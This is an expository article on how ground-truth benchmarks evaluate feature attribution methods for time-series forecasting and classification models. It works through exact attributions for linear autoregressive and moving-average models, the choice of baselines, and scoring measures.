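# Ground-truth benchmarks for feature attribution in time-series models

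## Time-series models, attribution methods and what counts as ground truth

Feature attribution methods break a machine-learning model's prediction down into scores, one for each input. If a model predicts a patient's risk of cardiac arrest from a day of heart-rate measurements, an attribution method scores each measurement by how much it contributed to the predicted risk. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, which often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

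Researchers cannot use ordinary data to tell which attribution method is right, because nobody knows the correct scores for a hospital record or an electricity-demand curve. For a ground-truth benchmark, they pick or build a model, task or dataset whose dependence on the past they already know, run the attribution methods on it, and compare the scores with that known dependence.

### Series, windows and lags

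A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, with $x_t$ for the value at step $t$. A univariate series tracks one quantity and a multivariate series tracks several. A forecasting model rarely reads the whole history. It reads an input window, meaning the most recent $p$ steps, and outputs an estimate of what comes next. In one-step forecasting, the set-up of Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, the prediction is

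$$\hat{x}_t = F(x_{t-1}, x_{t-2}, \dots, x_{t-p}),$$

where $F$ is the fitted model and the hat marks a prediction. The lag of an observation is its distance in time steps from the value that the model predicts, so $x_{t-3}$ sits at lag 3.

In multi-step forecasting, the model outputs the next $W$ values, so each observation has a different lag for each forecast. For example, the newest value in the window is at lag 1 from the first forecast and lag $W$ from the last. Each forecast therefore needs its own scores, and *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) proposes a separate array for each step. With $D$ variables and a window of $p$ steps, each array contains $p \times D$ scores.

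Many benchmarks use classification instead. The model reads a whole window and outputs one label. There is no future value to count back from, so researchers refer to time steps in the window rather than lags.

### From weighted sums to gated networks

An autoregressive model of order $p$, or AR($p$), is the simplest case:

$$x_t = a_0 + a_1 x_{t-1} + a_2 x_{t-2} + \dots + a_p x_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t .$$

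Here $a_k$ is the weight at lag $k$ and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. The full equation generates data, and dropping the noise term turns it into a forecasting model. Cardenas and his co-authors generate one of their test series from an AR(3) process with weights 0.4, 0 and −0.5, so the value at lag 2 does not directly affect the current value.

A lag with zero weight can still be correlated with the current value. In an AR(1) process with weight 0.9, the value two steps back has a correlation of 0.81 with the current one, but only because it affects the value in between. Statisticians remove this indirect correlation with the partial autocorrelation, which *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) defines as the correlation between two values after accounting for the lags between them.

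A vector autoregressive (VAR) model does the same for several series. The value $\mathbf{x}_t$ is now a list of $D$ numbers and each lag has a $D \times D$ matrix of weights:

$$\mathbf{x}_t = \mathbf{a}_0 + A_1 \mathbf{x}_{t-1} + \dots + A_p \mathbf{x}_{t-p} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t .$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $A_k$ is the weight of series $j$ at lag $k$ in the prediction of series $i$.

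A recurrent neural network has no such list of weights. It reads the window one step at a time and carries a summary of what it has read, the hidden state $h_t$. The plain version has the update

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b),$$

where training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$. A final layer turns the last hidden state into the prediction. An early observation can reach the output only by passing through every update after it, and in plain networks the gradient tends to vanish along the way.

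The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from the 1990s and addresses that problem. It adds a second store, the cell state $c_t$, and three gates that control what enters it, what stays and what leaves. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, print one symbol for every activation function; the usual LSTM has the sigmoid $\sigma$, with values between 0 and 1, in the gates, and the tanh, with values between −1 and 1, elsewhere:

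$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) && \text{(candidate)}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t && \text{(cell state)}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{(hidden state)}
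\end{aligned}
$$

The sign $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. At each step the cell keeps a fraction $f_t$ of its old content and adds a fraction $i_t$ of the new candidate. If the forget gate stayed at 0.9, about 12% of a stored value would remain after 20 steps. In a trained network the gate's value depends on the data, so the weight of a past observation changes from one window to the next.

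The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a smaller variant of the LSTM, with no separate cell state or output gate. An update gate $u_t$ mixes the old hidden state with a new candidate, $h_t = u_t \odot \tilde{h}_t + (1-u_t) \odot h_{t-1}$, and a reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. The update gate therefore sets both how much the GRU adds and how much it discards, while an LSTM can set these separately.

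### Attribution methods

From here on, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ is all the inputs in one window, in any order, and $R_i$ is the score of input $i$. The formulas follow the survey by Sarpong and Commey, with slightly different notation.

Saliency is the absolute value of the derivative, $R_i = |\partial F / \partial x_i|$. It measures how fast the prediction changes when input $i$ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Gradient times input multiplies the signed derivative by the value of the input, $R_i = x_i \, \partial F / \partial x_i$.

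Saliency and gradient times input both depend on the slope at a single point, so they can understate an input's contribution when the model saturates. For example, the model $F(x) = \tanh(x)$ has only one input. At $x = 3$ its output is 0.995, all of which comes from that input, but the slope is about 0.01. Saliency therefore gives 0.01, and gradient times input gives 0.03.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "nothing here", and it adds up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

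$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the tanh example with a baseline of 0, the path crosses the steep part of the curve and the score is 0.995.

Occlusion replaces one input with its baseline value, runs the model again and records the drop in the output, $R_i = F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } x'_i)$, so it needs no derivatives. On time series, researchers often replace a block of neighbouring steps together, because replacing a single value may barely change the output.

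Integrated gradients has a property that saliency and occlusion lack in general, completeness: the scores add up to the change in output between baseline and input,

$$\sum_i R_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

To prove completeness, let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over $i$ of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the derivative for input $i$, and the integral of $g'$ from 0 to 1 is $g(1) - g(0)$. Completeness puts the scores in the same units as the forecast, so a score of 2 on a forecast in degrees means two degrees of the forecast. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes roughly this point when it says that completeness grounds the magnitude and sign of the scores. Completeness does not make the split among inputs correct, since many different splits have the same total.

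Gradient times input satisfies completeness for networks of rectified linear units without bias terms, with zero as the baseline, although Sarpong and Commey's tables allow this only for linear models. Multiplying such a network's input by any positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and for any function that scales in this way, the products of input and gradient add up to the output.

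The methods give different attributions even for the product of two inputs, $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the point $(1, 1)$. This product is also a reasonable simplified model of an LSTM, which multiplies gates by signals at every step.

| Method and baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input (zero) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Occlusion, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
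| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing either factor removes the whole output, so occlusion counts the output twice. The last two rows come from the same method on the same prediction, and both are correct, but they use different baselines for comparison. With the baseline (1, 0), $x_1$ never changes, so all the credit goes to $x_2$.

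The right baseline for a time series is seldom obvious. Zero is the common default, but for a temperature series in degrees Celsius it means comparing the input with the freezing point. The training mean is safer, although a flat window at the mean may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Cardenas and colleagues fill a missing lag with either a linear regression on the other lags or a one-step forecast from the model under study, so that the filled-in window still behaves like the series.

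#### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. In attribution the players are the inputs. For any subset $S$ of inputs, let $v(S)$ be the prediction when the model "knows" only those in $S$. Add the inputs one at a time in random order, record how much $v$ changes when input $i$ arrives, and average over all orders:

$$R_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

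These scores are complete by construction, meaning that they sum to the prediction minus the value of $v$ when no inputs are known. Computing them exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs. A window of 50 steps and 50 variables has 2,500 inputs, so in practice researchers estimate the scores by sampling.

A network cannot run with inputs missing, however, and $v(S)$ depends on how one fills the gaps. The marginal version, which many authors call interventional, draws the absent inputs independently of the present ones. The conditional version draws them from their distribution given the present ones:

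$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of absent inputs, $X$ is a random window from the data, and $x$ is the window under explanation. The two versions agree when the inputs are independent, which they rarely are in a time series.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the drawbacks of both versions. The marginal version never gives a score to an input that the model ignores, but it feeds the model windows that could not occur, such as a smooth temperature curve with one value taken from another season. The conditional version avoids those windows, but it needs a further model of how the inputs depend on each other, and it can give a score to an ignored input that carries information about one the model uses. Some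 researchers consider this a fault, while others want it. According to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), neither version is right in general, and the choice depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model or the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) gives gene expression in blood cancer as a case for the conditional version, because the biology is what matters there. In a benchmark, the same conditional score can therefore be an error or a correct answer, depending on what the designers chose as the truth.

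#### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output and works backwards. The output unit begins with a relevance equal to the prediction, and each unit passes its relevance down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed. If unit $i$ has activation $x_i$ and reaches unit $j$ with weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution is $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ and the basic rule is

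$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the input scores sum to the prediction. A common variant adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by numbers near zero, which absorbs a little relevance. The rule suits weighted sums, but some networks also multiply two signals, as an LSTM does with a gate and a candidate. Different versions of LRP divide the relevance between these two factors differently.

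### Three things that go by the name of ground truth

Some benchmarks treat the data-generating process as the ground truth. The researchers wrote the equation that produced the series, so they know which lags appear in it. Other benchmarks use the function that the trained model computes, which is what an attribution method has access to. A third group plants a signal at a recorded place in the data and treats that place as the right answer. People easily confuse the three because they coincide in well-behaved experiments, but they can differ in others.

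Suppose a series follows $x_t = 0.5\, x_{t-1}$ with no noise. The process uses lag 1 and nothing else. Since $x_{t-1}$ is itself $0.5\, x_{t-2}$, two models forecast the series perfectly:

$$F_A = 0.5\, x_{t-1}, \qquad F_B = 0.25\, x_{t-2}.$$

Model B does not use lag 1. An attribution method that assigns all the importance to lag 2 therefore describes B exactly, but a benchmark that scores it against the process that generated the series would give it zero. No amount of test data from this series can distinguish the two models.

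Noise weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. In an AR(1) process with a weight of 0.99, the best forecast explains 98% of the variance using lag 1 alone and 96% using lag 2 alone, so a network that relied on the wrong lag would still look well trained.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* builds a more general version of the noise-free case. Whenever $x_{t-1} = \delta x_{t-2}$ holds throughout the data, adding any multiple of $x_{t-1} - \delta x_{t-2}$ to a model leaves every forecast unchanged, because the added term is always zero. It does change the model's slopes, and so changes the scores from gradient methods. The paper calls this an error because two models that agree on every window that can occur should receive the same scores. The opposite view is at least as natural for someone debugging a network, who wants to know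 which weights it has and what it will do when a sensor fails and the relation between neighbouring values breaks. So even "the function the model computes" is ambiguous unless one specifies the set of inputs.

According to the same paper, a model's true dependence is known by construction if the model is simple enough to write down, such as a linear VAR with known coefficients. Otherwise, the data-generating process has to serve as a stand-in, and a low score can mean either that the network learned the wrong thing or that the attribution method explained it badly. One of the experiments by Cardenas and colleagues has a mild form of this problem. They simulated a series from an ARMA(3,3) process, which has three autoregressive terms and three weighted past noise terms, and an automatic procedure fitted a model with five autoregressive terms. An attribution score on lag 4 could be accurate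 for that model, and it would not be a sign of bad learning either, since past noise terms are equivalent to a long tail of small lag weights.

Planted signals bring a different problem, redundancy. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generate windows of 50 variables by 50 steps, add 1 to a block of cells in one class and subtract 1 in the other, and treat the block as the informative set. In their larger blocks, more than 35% of the 2,500 cells, or over 875, carry the signal. Suppose each cell also has independent noise of variance 1, and a classifier sums only 25 of the signal cells. The sum averages +25 in one class and −25 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5, so the classifier errs about three times in ten million. A faithful attribution for this classifier would highlight under 3% of the planted block.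 Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model need not use all the informative features.

Planting is still informative when the remaining cells are pure noise and unrelated to the label. A model then gains nothing in the long run by using those cells, so high attribution scores there suggest a bad explanation or an overfitted model. Low scores in part of the planted block are much weaker evidence of either problem.

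### Scoring an attribution against the truth

Most benchmarks reduce the ground truth to a set of relevant inputs and measure how well the high-scoring inputs match it. For example, a test in *Temporal Functional Circuits* (2026) uses the series $x_t = 0.6\, x_{t-3} + 0.25\, x_{t-12}$ plus noise and a window of 96 steps, so 2 of the 96 inputs, lags 3 and 12, are relevant. Suppose a method gives lag 3 a score of 0.40, four irrelevant lags 0.10 each, and lag 12 a score of 0.08, and spreads the remaining 0.12 evenly over the other 90 lags.

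| Measure | Calculation | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 5 | relevant inputs among the 5 highest scores, divided by 5 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Recall at 5 | relevant inputs among the 5 highest scores, divided by all relevant inputs | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| AUPRC | area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off moves down the ranking | 0.67 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | sum of scores on relevant inputs, divided by the sum of all scores | 0.48 |
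| Relevance rank accuracy | relevant inputs among the $K$ highest scores, divided by $K$, where $K$ is the number of relevant inputs | 1/2 = 0.50 |

Precision and recall require a cut-off, but AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, does not. A standard way to compute it is to average the precision at each rank where a relevant input appears. Lag 3 is at rank 1 with precision 1/1 and lag 12 is at rank 6 with precision 2/6, so the mean is 0.67. Whether a value is good depends on how rare the relevant inputs are. In the actual test, integrated gradients reached an AUPRC of 0.53, far above the 0.07 of a random ranking.

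Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, introduced mass accuracy and rank accuracy for images, where the relevant set is the pixels of an object. They wanted measures that do not require full coverage, because a trained classifier may rely on only part of the object. Mass accuracy fits that aim, since a method that puts all its attribution on one relevant input gets a perfect 1, even though its recall may be close to zero. Rank accuracy is stricter because a perfect score requires every relevant input to rank above all the others.

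Mass accuracy also requires non-negative scores, but most methods return signed ones. Evaluators have to take absolute values, square the scores or drop the negative ones, and this choice can change the result. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of turning colour-channel scores into one positive number per pixel and reported the best result for each method, so their results are optimistic for all of them.

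Ismail and colleagues weight precision and recall by the attribution scores. They cut the ranking where the top inputs hold a given share of the total score, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Weighted precision is the total score of the relevant inputs above the cut divided by the total score of all inputs above the cut. Weighted recall divides the same numerator by the total score of all relevant inputs. At a cut of 100%, weighted precision equals mass accuracy. They report the areas under the precision and recall curves as AUP and AUR, and the area under precision and recall together as AUPR. None of these is interchangeable with the unweighted AUPRC, despite the similar names.

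None of the five measures in the table depends on how credit is divided among the relevant inputs. If the method in the example had swapped the scores of lag 3 and lag 12, every value would be the same, even though lag 3 has more than twice the weight of lag 12. Checking how credit is divided requires a model whose correct numerical attributions are known.

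## Exact attributions in linear autoregressive models

A linear autoregressive model meets that requirement because a few lines of algebra give the correct score for every lag. The algebra requires care when the model forecasts several steps ahead or has moving-average terms, and one published set of formulas is wrong for the moving-average case.

### One-step forecasts

Take the AR($p$) forecast $F(x) = a_0 + \sum_k a_k x_{t-k}$ and let $b_k$ be the baseline for lag $k$. If the lags in a set $S$ have their observed values and all others sit at their baselines, the forecast is

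$$v(S) = a_0 + \sum_{k \in S} a_k x_{t-k} + \sum_{k \notin S} a_k b_k .$$

Adding lag $w$ to the set replaces $a_w b_w$ with $a_w x_{t-w}$ and leaves every other term alone. The forecast therefore changes by $a_w (x_{t-w} - b_w)$, whatever $S$ contains. The Shapley value is an average of these changes over all orders, and an average of identical numbers is that number:

$$R_w = a_w\,(x_{t-w} - b_w).$$

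Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022) prove this formula for AR models in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the SHAP family of methods, gives the same result for any linear model, using the mean of each input as its baseline and assuming that the inputs are independent. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* notes that marginal Shapley values do not need this assumption, because the average of a linear function depends only on the averages of its inputs. Conditional Shapley values, however, depend on correlations between lags even in a linear model.

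Occlusion also gives $a_w(x_{t-w} - b_w)$. Integrated gradients gives the same result because the slope is $a_w$ everywhere on the path from the baseline to the input. Gradient times input gives $a_w x_{t-w}$, which is the same formula with a baseline of zero. Saliency gives only the size of the coefficient, $|a_w|$.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion, LRP and DeepLIFT give the same attributions on linear models when the baseline is zero. DeepLIFT works backwards through a network as LRP does, but it tracks how much each unit's activation differs from its activation at the baseline.

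For the AR(3) model with coefficients 0.4, 0 and −0.5, suppose the last three values are 1, 2 and −1, newest first. The forecast is 0.9.

| Lag | Coefficient | Past value | Score, baseline 0 | Score, baseline 1 | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Sum | | | 0.9 | 1.0 | |

With a baseline of 1, lag 1 scores zero despite its coefficient of 0.4, because its observed value equals the baseline. The scores now sum to 1.0, since the forecast at this baseline is −0.1. Lag 2 scores zero under any baseline.

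The saliency column matches the baseline-0 column only because both values with nonzero coefficients have magnitude 1. If the newest value were 3, the baseline-0 scores would be 1.2, 0 and 0.5, while saliency would stay at 0.4, 0 and 0.5 and rank the two nonzero lags in the opposite order. Ancona and colleagues give a financial example of the same reversal. An investor puts 100,000 dollars into one investment and 1,000 into another, and the total grows to $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The second investment has the larger coefficient, so an extra dollar would earn more there, but the first accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars.

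### Several steps ahead and several series

To forecast two steps ahead, an AR model uses its own first forecast in place of the value it has not yet seen. In the AR(3) example, the second forecast is $0.4\,\hat{x}_t - 0.5\,x_{t-2}$, and substituting $\hat{x}_t = 0.4\,x_{t-1} - 0.5\,x_{t-3}$ gives

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = 0.16\,x_{t-1} - 0.5\,x_{t-2} - 0.2\,x_{t-3}.$$

On the same window, with a zero baseline, the scores for the second forecast are 0.16, −1.0 and 0.2. The second-newest value had no effect on the first forecast but has by far the largest effect on the second, because it is now at lag 3, where the coefficient is −0.5. The newest value is now at lag 2, where the coefficient is zero, so its weight of 0.16 comes entirely from its effect on the first forecast.

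The same substitution works at any horizon. If $w_k^{(h)}$ is the weight of $x_{t-k}$ in the forecast $h$ steps ahead, then

$$w_k^{(h+1)} = w_1^{(h)} a_k + w_{k+1}^{(h)}, \qquad w_{p+1}^{(h)} = 0.$$

This gives −0.436, −0.2 and −0.08 for the third forecast. A benchmark that labelled only the newest and third-newest values as relevant at every horizon would therefore penalize a correct attribution from the second forecast onwards.

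In a VAR model, the score of series $j$ at lag $k$ in the forecast of series $i$ is the matrix entry $(A_k)_{ij}$ times the difference between the observed value and its baseline. With one lag, the two-step weights are the entries of $A_1^2$. If series 3 affects only series 2, and series 2 affects only series 1, then series 3 has zero weight in the one-step forecast of series 1 but nonzero weight in the two-step forecast.

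### Moving-average terms

A moving-average model predicts from past shocks, the unpredictable parts of earlier values. The simplest, MA(1), is $x_t = \varepsilon_t + \theta\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$. The input window doesn't contain the shocks, so one must rewrite the forecast $\theta\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$ in terms of observed values to get its lag weights.

Villani and colleagues do this by replacing each past shock with a first difference of the series, $\varepsilon_{t-1} = x_{t-1} - x_{t-2}$. For $\theta = 0.5$, this gives weights of 0.5 at lag 1 and −0.5 at lag 2. The replacement is correct for a random walk, in which each value is the previous value plus a shock, but not for moving-average processes in general. In this MA(1) process, the first difference is $\varepsilon_{t-1} - 0.5\,\varepsilon_{t-2} - 0.5\,\varepsilon_{t-3}$.

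The correct route starts from the model itself, which says that $\varepsilon_{t-1} = x_{t-1} - 0.5\,\varepsilon_{t-2}$. Applying this again to $\varepsilon_{t-2}$, then to $\varepsilon_{t-3}$ and so on, gives

$$\hat{x}_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} - 0.25\,x_{t-2} + 0.125\,x_{t-3} - \dots$$

The weight at lag $k$ is $-(-\theta)^k$. The table compares these weights with the substituted weights and with those of the best linear forecast from two past values, for shocks of variance 1.

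| Forecast of the MA(1) series | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.250 |
| First-difference substitution | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.125 |
| Best linear forecast from two values | 0.476 | −0.190 | – | – | 1.012 |
| Correct inversion, full past | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.125 | −0.0625 | 1.000 |

The substituted forecast achieves only half of the possible improvement over the mean. A benchmark that used its weights as ground truth would give a low score to a network that had learned to forecast the series well. The third row also matters for benchmarks because real models read finite windows. When the window is short, the best forecaster's weights differ somewhat from the first few terms of the infinite series. With $\theta = 0.5$ the difference soon becomes negligible as the window grows, but with $\theta = 0.95$ the weight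 at lag 20 is still −0.36. Pure AR models avoid this issue because the best AR($p$) forecast needs only the last $p$ values, as the course notes *Forecasting ARMA Models* state.

The general method covers ARMA models. Collect the autoregressive coefficients in a polynomial $\phi(z) = 1 - \phi_1 z - \dots - \phi_p z^p$ and the moving-average coefficients in $\theta(z) = 1 + \theta_1 z + \dots + \theta_q z^q$. LibreTexts' *Causality and Invertibility* gives the theorem that the current shock is a weighted sum of present and past values, with weights from the power series

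$$\pi(z) = \frac{\phi(z)}{\theta(z)} = 1 + \pi_1 z + \pi_2 z^2 + \dots$$

For a series with mean zero, moving the past values to the other side of the equation gives the forecast $\hat{x}_t = -\sum_{j \ge 1} \pi_j x_{t-j}$, so the lag weights are $-\pi_j$. Each lag's attribution is again its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline.

The theorem requires that $\theta(z)$ have no zeros on or inside the unit circle, which for MA(1) means $|\theta| < 1$. A researcher can still simulate an MA(1) series with $\theta = 5$, but the expansion then gives weights of 5, −25, 125 and so on. LibreTexts shows that an MA(1) series with $\theta = 5$ and normal shocks of variance 1 is indistinguishable from one with $\theta = 1/5$ and normal shocks of variance 25. The best forecaster for either series has weights 0.2, −0.04 and 0.008 at the first three lags, and these belong in the ground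 truth whichever equation generated the data.

LibreTexts also works through the ARMA(1,1) process $x_t = 0.7\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t + 0.3\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$. Its forecast weights are 1, −0.3, 0.09, −0.027 and so on. The first-difference substitution correctly gives the first two weights, which are the largest, but none after that. The correct weight at lag $k$ is $(\phi + \theta)(-\theta)^{k-1}$, and the substitution matches it at lag 2 only because $0.7 + 0.3 = 1$. Someone who checked the substitution only on this example could easily miss the mistake.

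The coefficients in a generating equation can mislead in another way. The ARMA(2,2) equation

$$x_t = 0.4\,x_{t-1} + 0.21\,x_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t + 0.6\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + 0.09\,\varepsilon_{t-2}$$

looks quite different from the ARMA(1,1) process above, but its two polynomials share a factor. Cancelling it leaves the same process and therefore the same lag weights.

Villani and colleagues also use the first-difference step in their formulas for ARMA and VARMAX, the vector version with external inputs. Their MA proposition omits a minus sign that their proof has on the last lag. The VARMAX formula keeps only the diagonal entries of the coefficient matrices, which describe a series' effect on its own forecast, so it omits the effects of one series on another. The AR result is unaffected. In the other cases, the attribution is still a coefficient times the difference from the baseline once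 the coefficients are corrected.

Dufour (2008) gives a general method for forecasting further ahead, which is to write the future value as a weighted sum of shocks, drop the shocks that have not happened yet, and convert the rest into observed values. For an MA(1) process forecast two steps ahead, no shocks remain after the future ones are dropped, so the best forecast is the mean and every past value has an attribution of zero.

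### Linear recurrences with a hidden state

The MA(1) forecaster is already a small recurrent network. It can store its latest estimate of the shock, $h_t = x_t - 0.5\,h_{t-1}$, and output $0.5\,h_t$ as the next forecast. More generally, let the hidden state be a vector and remove the tanh and the bias from the plain recurrent network:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = C h_t .$$

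Starting from a state of zero and substituting the first equation into itself gives

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = CB\,x_t + CAB\,x_{t-1} + CA^2B\,x_{t-2} + \dots$$

The observation at lag $k$ has weight $CA^{k-1}B$, where the newest observation is at lag 1. Engineers call this sequence of weights the impulse response because it is the output after a single input of 1 followed by zeros. For the MA(1) forecaster, $A = -0.5$, $B = 1$ and $C = 0.5$, so the weights at lags 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, −0.25 and 0.125.

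These weights need not be largest for the most recent inputs. Suppose the state has two units, one keeping 90% of its content at each step and the other 50%. Both receive the input with weight 1, and the output is 0.2 times the first minus 0.2 times the second. The weights at lags 1 to 5 are then 0, 0.08, 0.112, 0.121 and 0.119. The first weight is zero because the newest observation's contributions through the two units cancel. This is a useful test because an attribution method that took absolute values inside the network would give the newest observation a nonzero attribution.

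In a linear recurrence, as in an LSTM, each observation passes through every later update. The linear recurrence still has one fixed weight per lag, so recurrence alone cannot be the reason an LSTM lacks fixed lag weights.

### A VAR as the reference for a neural forecaster

Researchers also use the linear formula to interpret the scores of networks whose true attributions are unknown. Naviglio and Lillo (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics*, forecast the return (the relative change in price from one trade to the next) and the signed volume (positive when a buyer initiated the trade, negative when a seller did) for ten NASDAQ stocks. They fitted a VAR model and a feed-forward network with three hidden layers, each using 20 lags of both series, to data from June 2024. On held-out data, the network explained more of the variance in returns than the VAR for nine of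 the ten stocks, but neither explained much. The network explained at most 12%.

An exact Shapley calculation was infeasible with 40 inputs, so Naviglio and Lillo used DeepExplainer, an approximation that builds on DeepLIFT and averages over a background sample. For the VAR, they had the exact attribution, which is each coefficient times the difference between the lagged value and its background mean. Under this formula, the score of the last signed volume forms a straight line when plotted against that volume and is roughly flat when plotted against the last return, apart from the effect of any correlation between the two inputs.

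The network's scores departed from these patterns in two ways. For the stocks with finer price steps, the score of the last signed volume levelled off for large trades instead of following a straight line. It was nearly flat against the last return, as in the linear case. The score of the last return, however, varied with the last signed volume. When the previous trade had not moved the price, this score pushed the forecast towards more trading in the same direction, and when the price had moved, it pushed the other way. Naviglio and Lillo wrote a small parametric model with these two effects that forecast about as well as the network.

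In this design the VAR supplies a reference pattern but does not test DeepExplainer, so a bend in the curve could come from the network or from DeepExplainer's approximation. Naviglio and Lillo compared the network's average forecasts with averages in the data, and the main patterns agreed. That supports the forecasts but cannot confirm how DeepExplainer divided each one among the 40 inputs. The parametric model's accuracy is better, though still indirect, evidence that the effects are real.

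### Errors that a linear test can detect

A linear test is good at catching mistakes in code. Suppose a program reverses the time axis, so that the AR(3) example returns 0.5, 0 and 0.4 instead of 0.4, 0 and 0.5. With a window of three steps, precision and recall at 2 are still perfect because lags 1 and 3 have the highest scores, but comparing the returned values with the exact ones reveals the mistake.

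The effect of the baseline is just as easy to check. Suppose a temperature series has a mean of 20 degrees and the forecast is $2 + 0.9\,x_{t-1}$. If the latest value is 21, its score is 18.9 with a baseline of zero and 0.9 with the mean as baseline. Gradient times input gives 18.9 on the raw data, but 0.9 if the software first subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, and the score is then converted back to degrees. Two correct programs can therefore give scores that differ by a factor of 21 because only one of them standardizes the data.

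Normalisation can also go wrong. Many programs turn scores into shares by dividing them by their sum. In the two-step example, the scores 0.16, −1.0 and 0.2 add up to −0.64, so this reverses every sign. LRP has a related problem with intercepts. If the AR(3) model had an intercept of 1, its one-step forecast would be 1.9, and the basic rule would divide all of it between lags 1 and 3, giving them scores of 0.84 and 1.06. The version that Ancona and colleagues analyse counts the intercept as a contributor, which keeps the scores at 0.4 and 0.5.

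A linear model cannot expose sampling error in a Shapley estimator that adds inputs in random order, because every order gives the same result and a single order is exact. In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) tested Shapley estimators on DLinear, a forecaster that splits each window into a smooth trend and a remainder and applies a linear model to each. They trained it on weather, electricity-transformer and exchange-rate data, so the model is realistic, but each input's exact score is still its slope times its difference from the baseline. An estimator that adds inputs in random order matched the exact scores on all three datasets, as it would have with only one order. The test did expose bias in a second estimator, which considers only small groups of related inputs and is biased by design. Its scores had correlations of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.87 with the exact ones.

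Sampling error appears in a linear model if the scores explain the squared error of the forecast instead of the forecast itself, as they do in TempShap's main method. Suppose the true value in the AR(3) example is 1. The squared error is 1 with all inputs at zero and 0.01 with all of them present. If lag 1 is added first, it reduces the error by 0.64, and lag 3 then reduces it by 0.35. If lag 3 is added first, it reduces the error by 0.75, and lag 1 then reduces it by 0.24. The exact Shapley values are the averages over all orders, 0.44 for lag 1 and 0.55 for lag 3, and no single order gives them.

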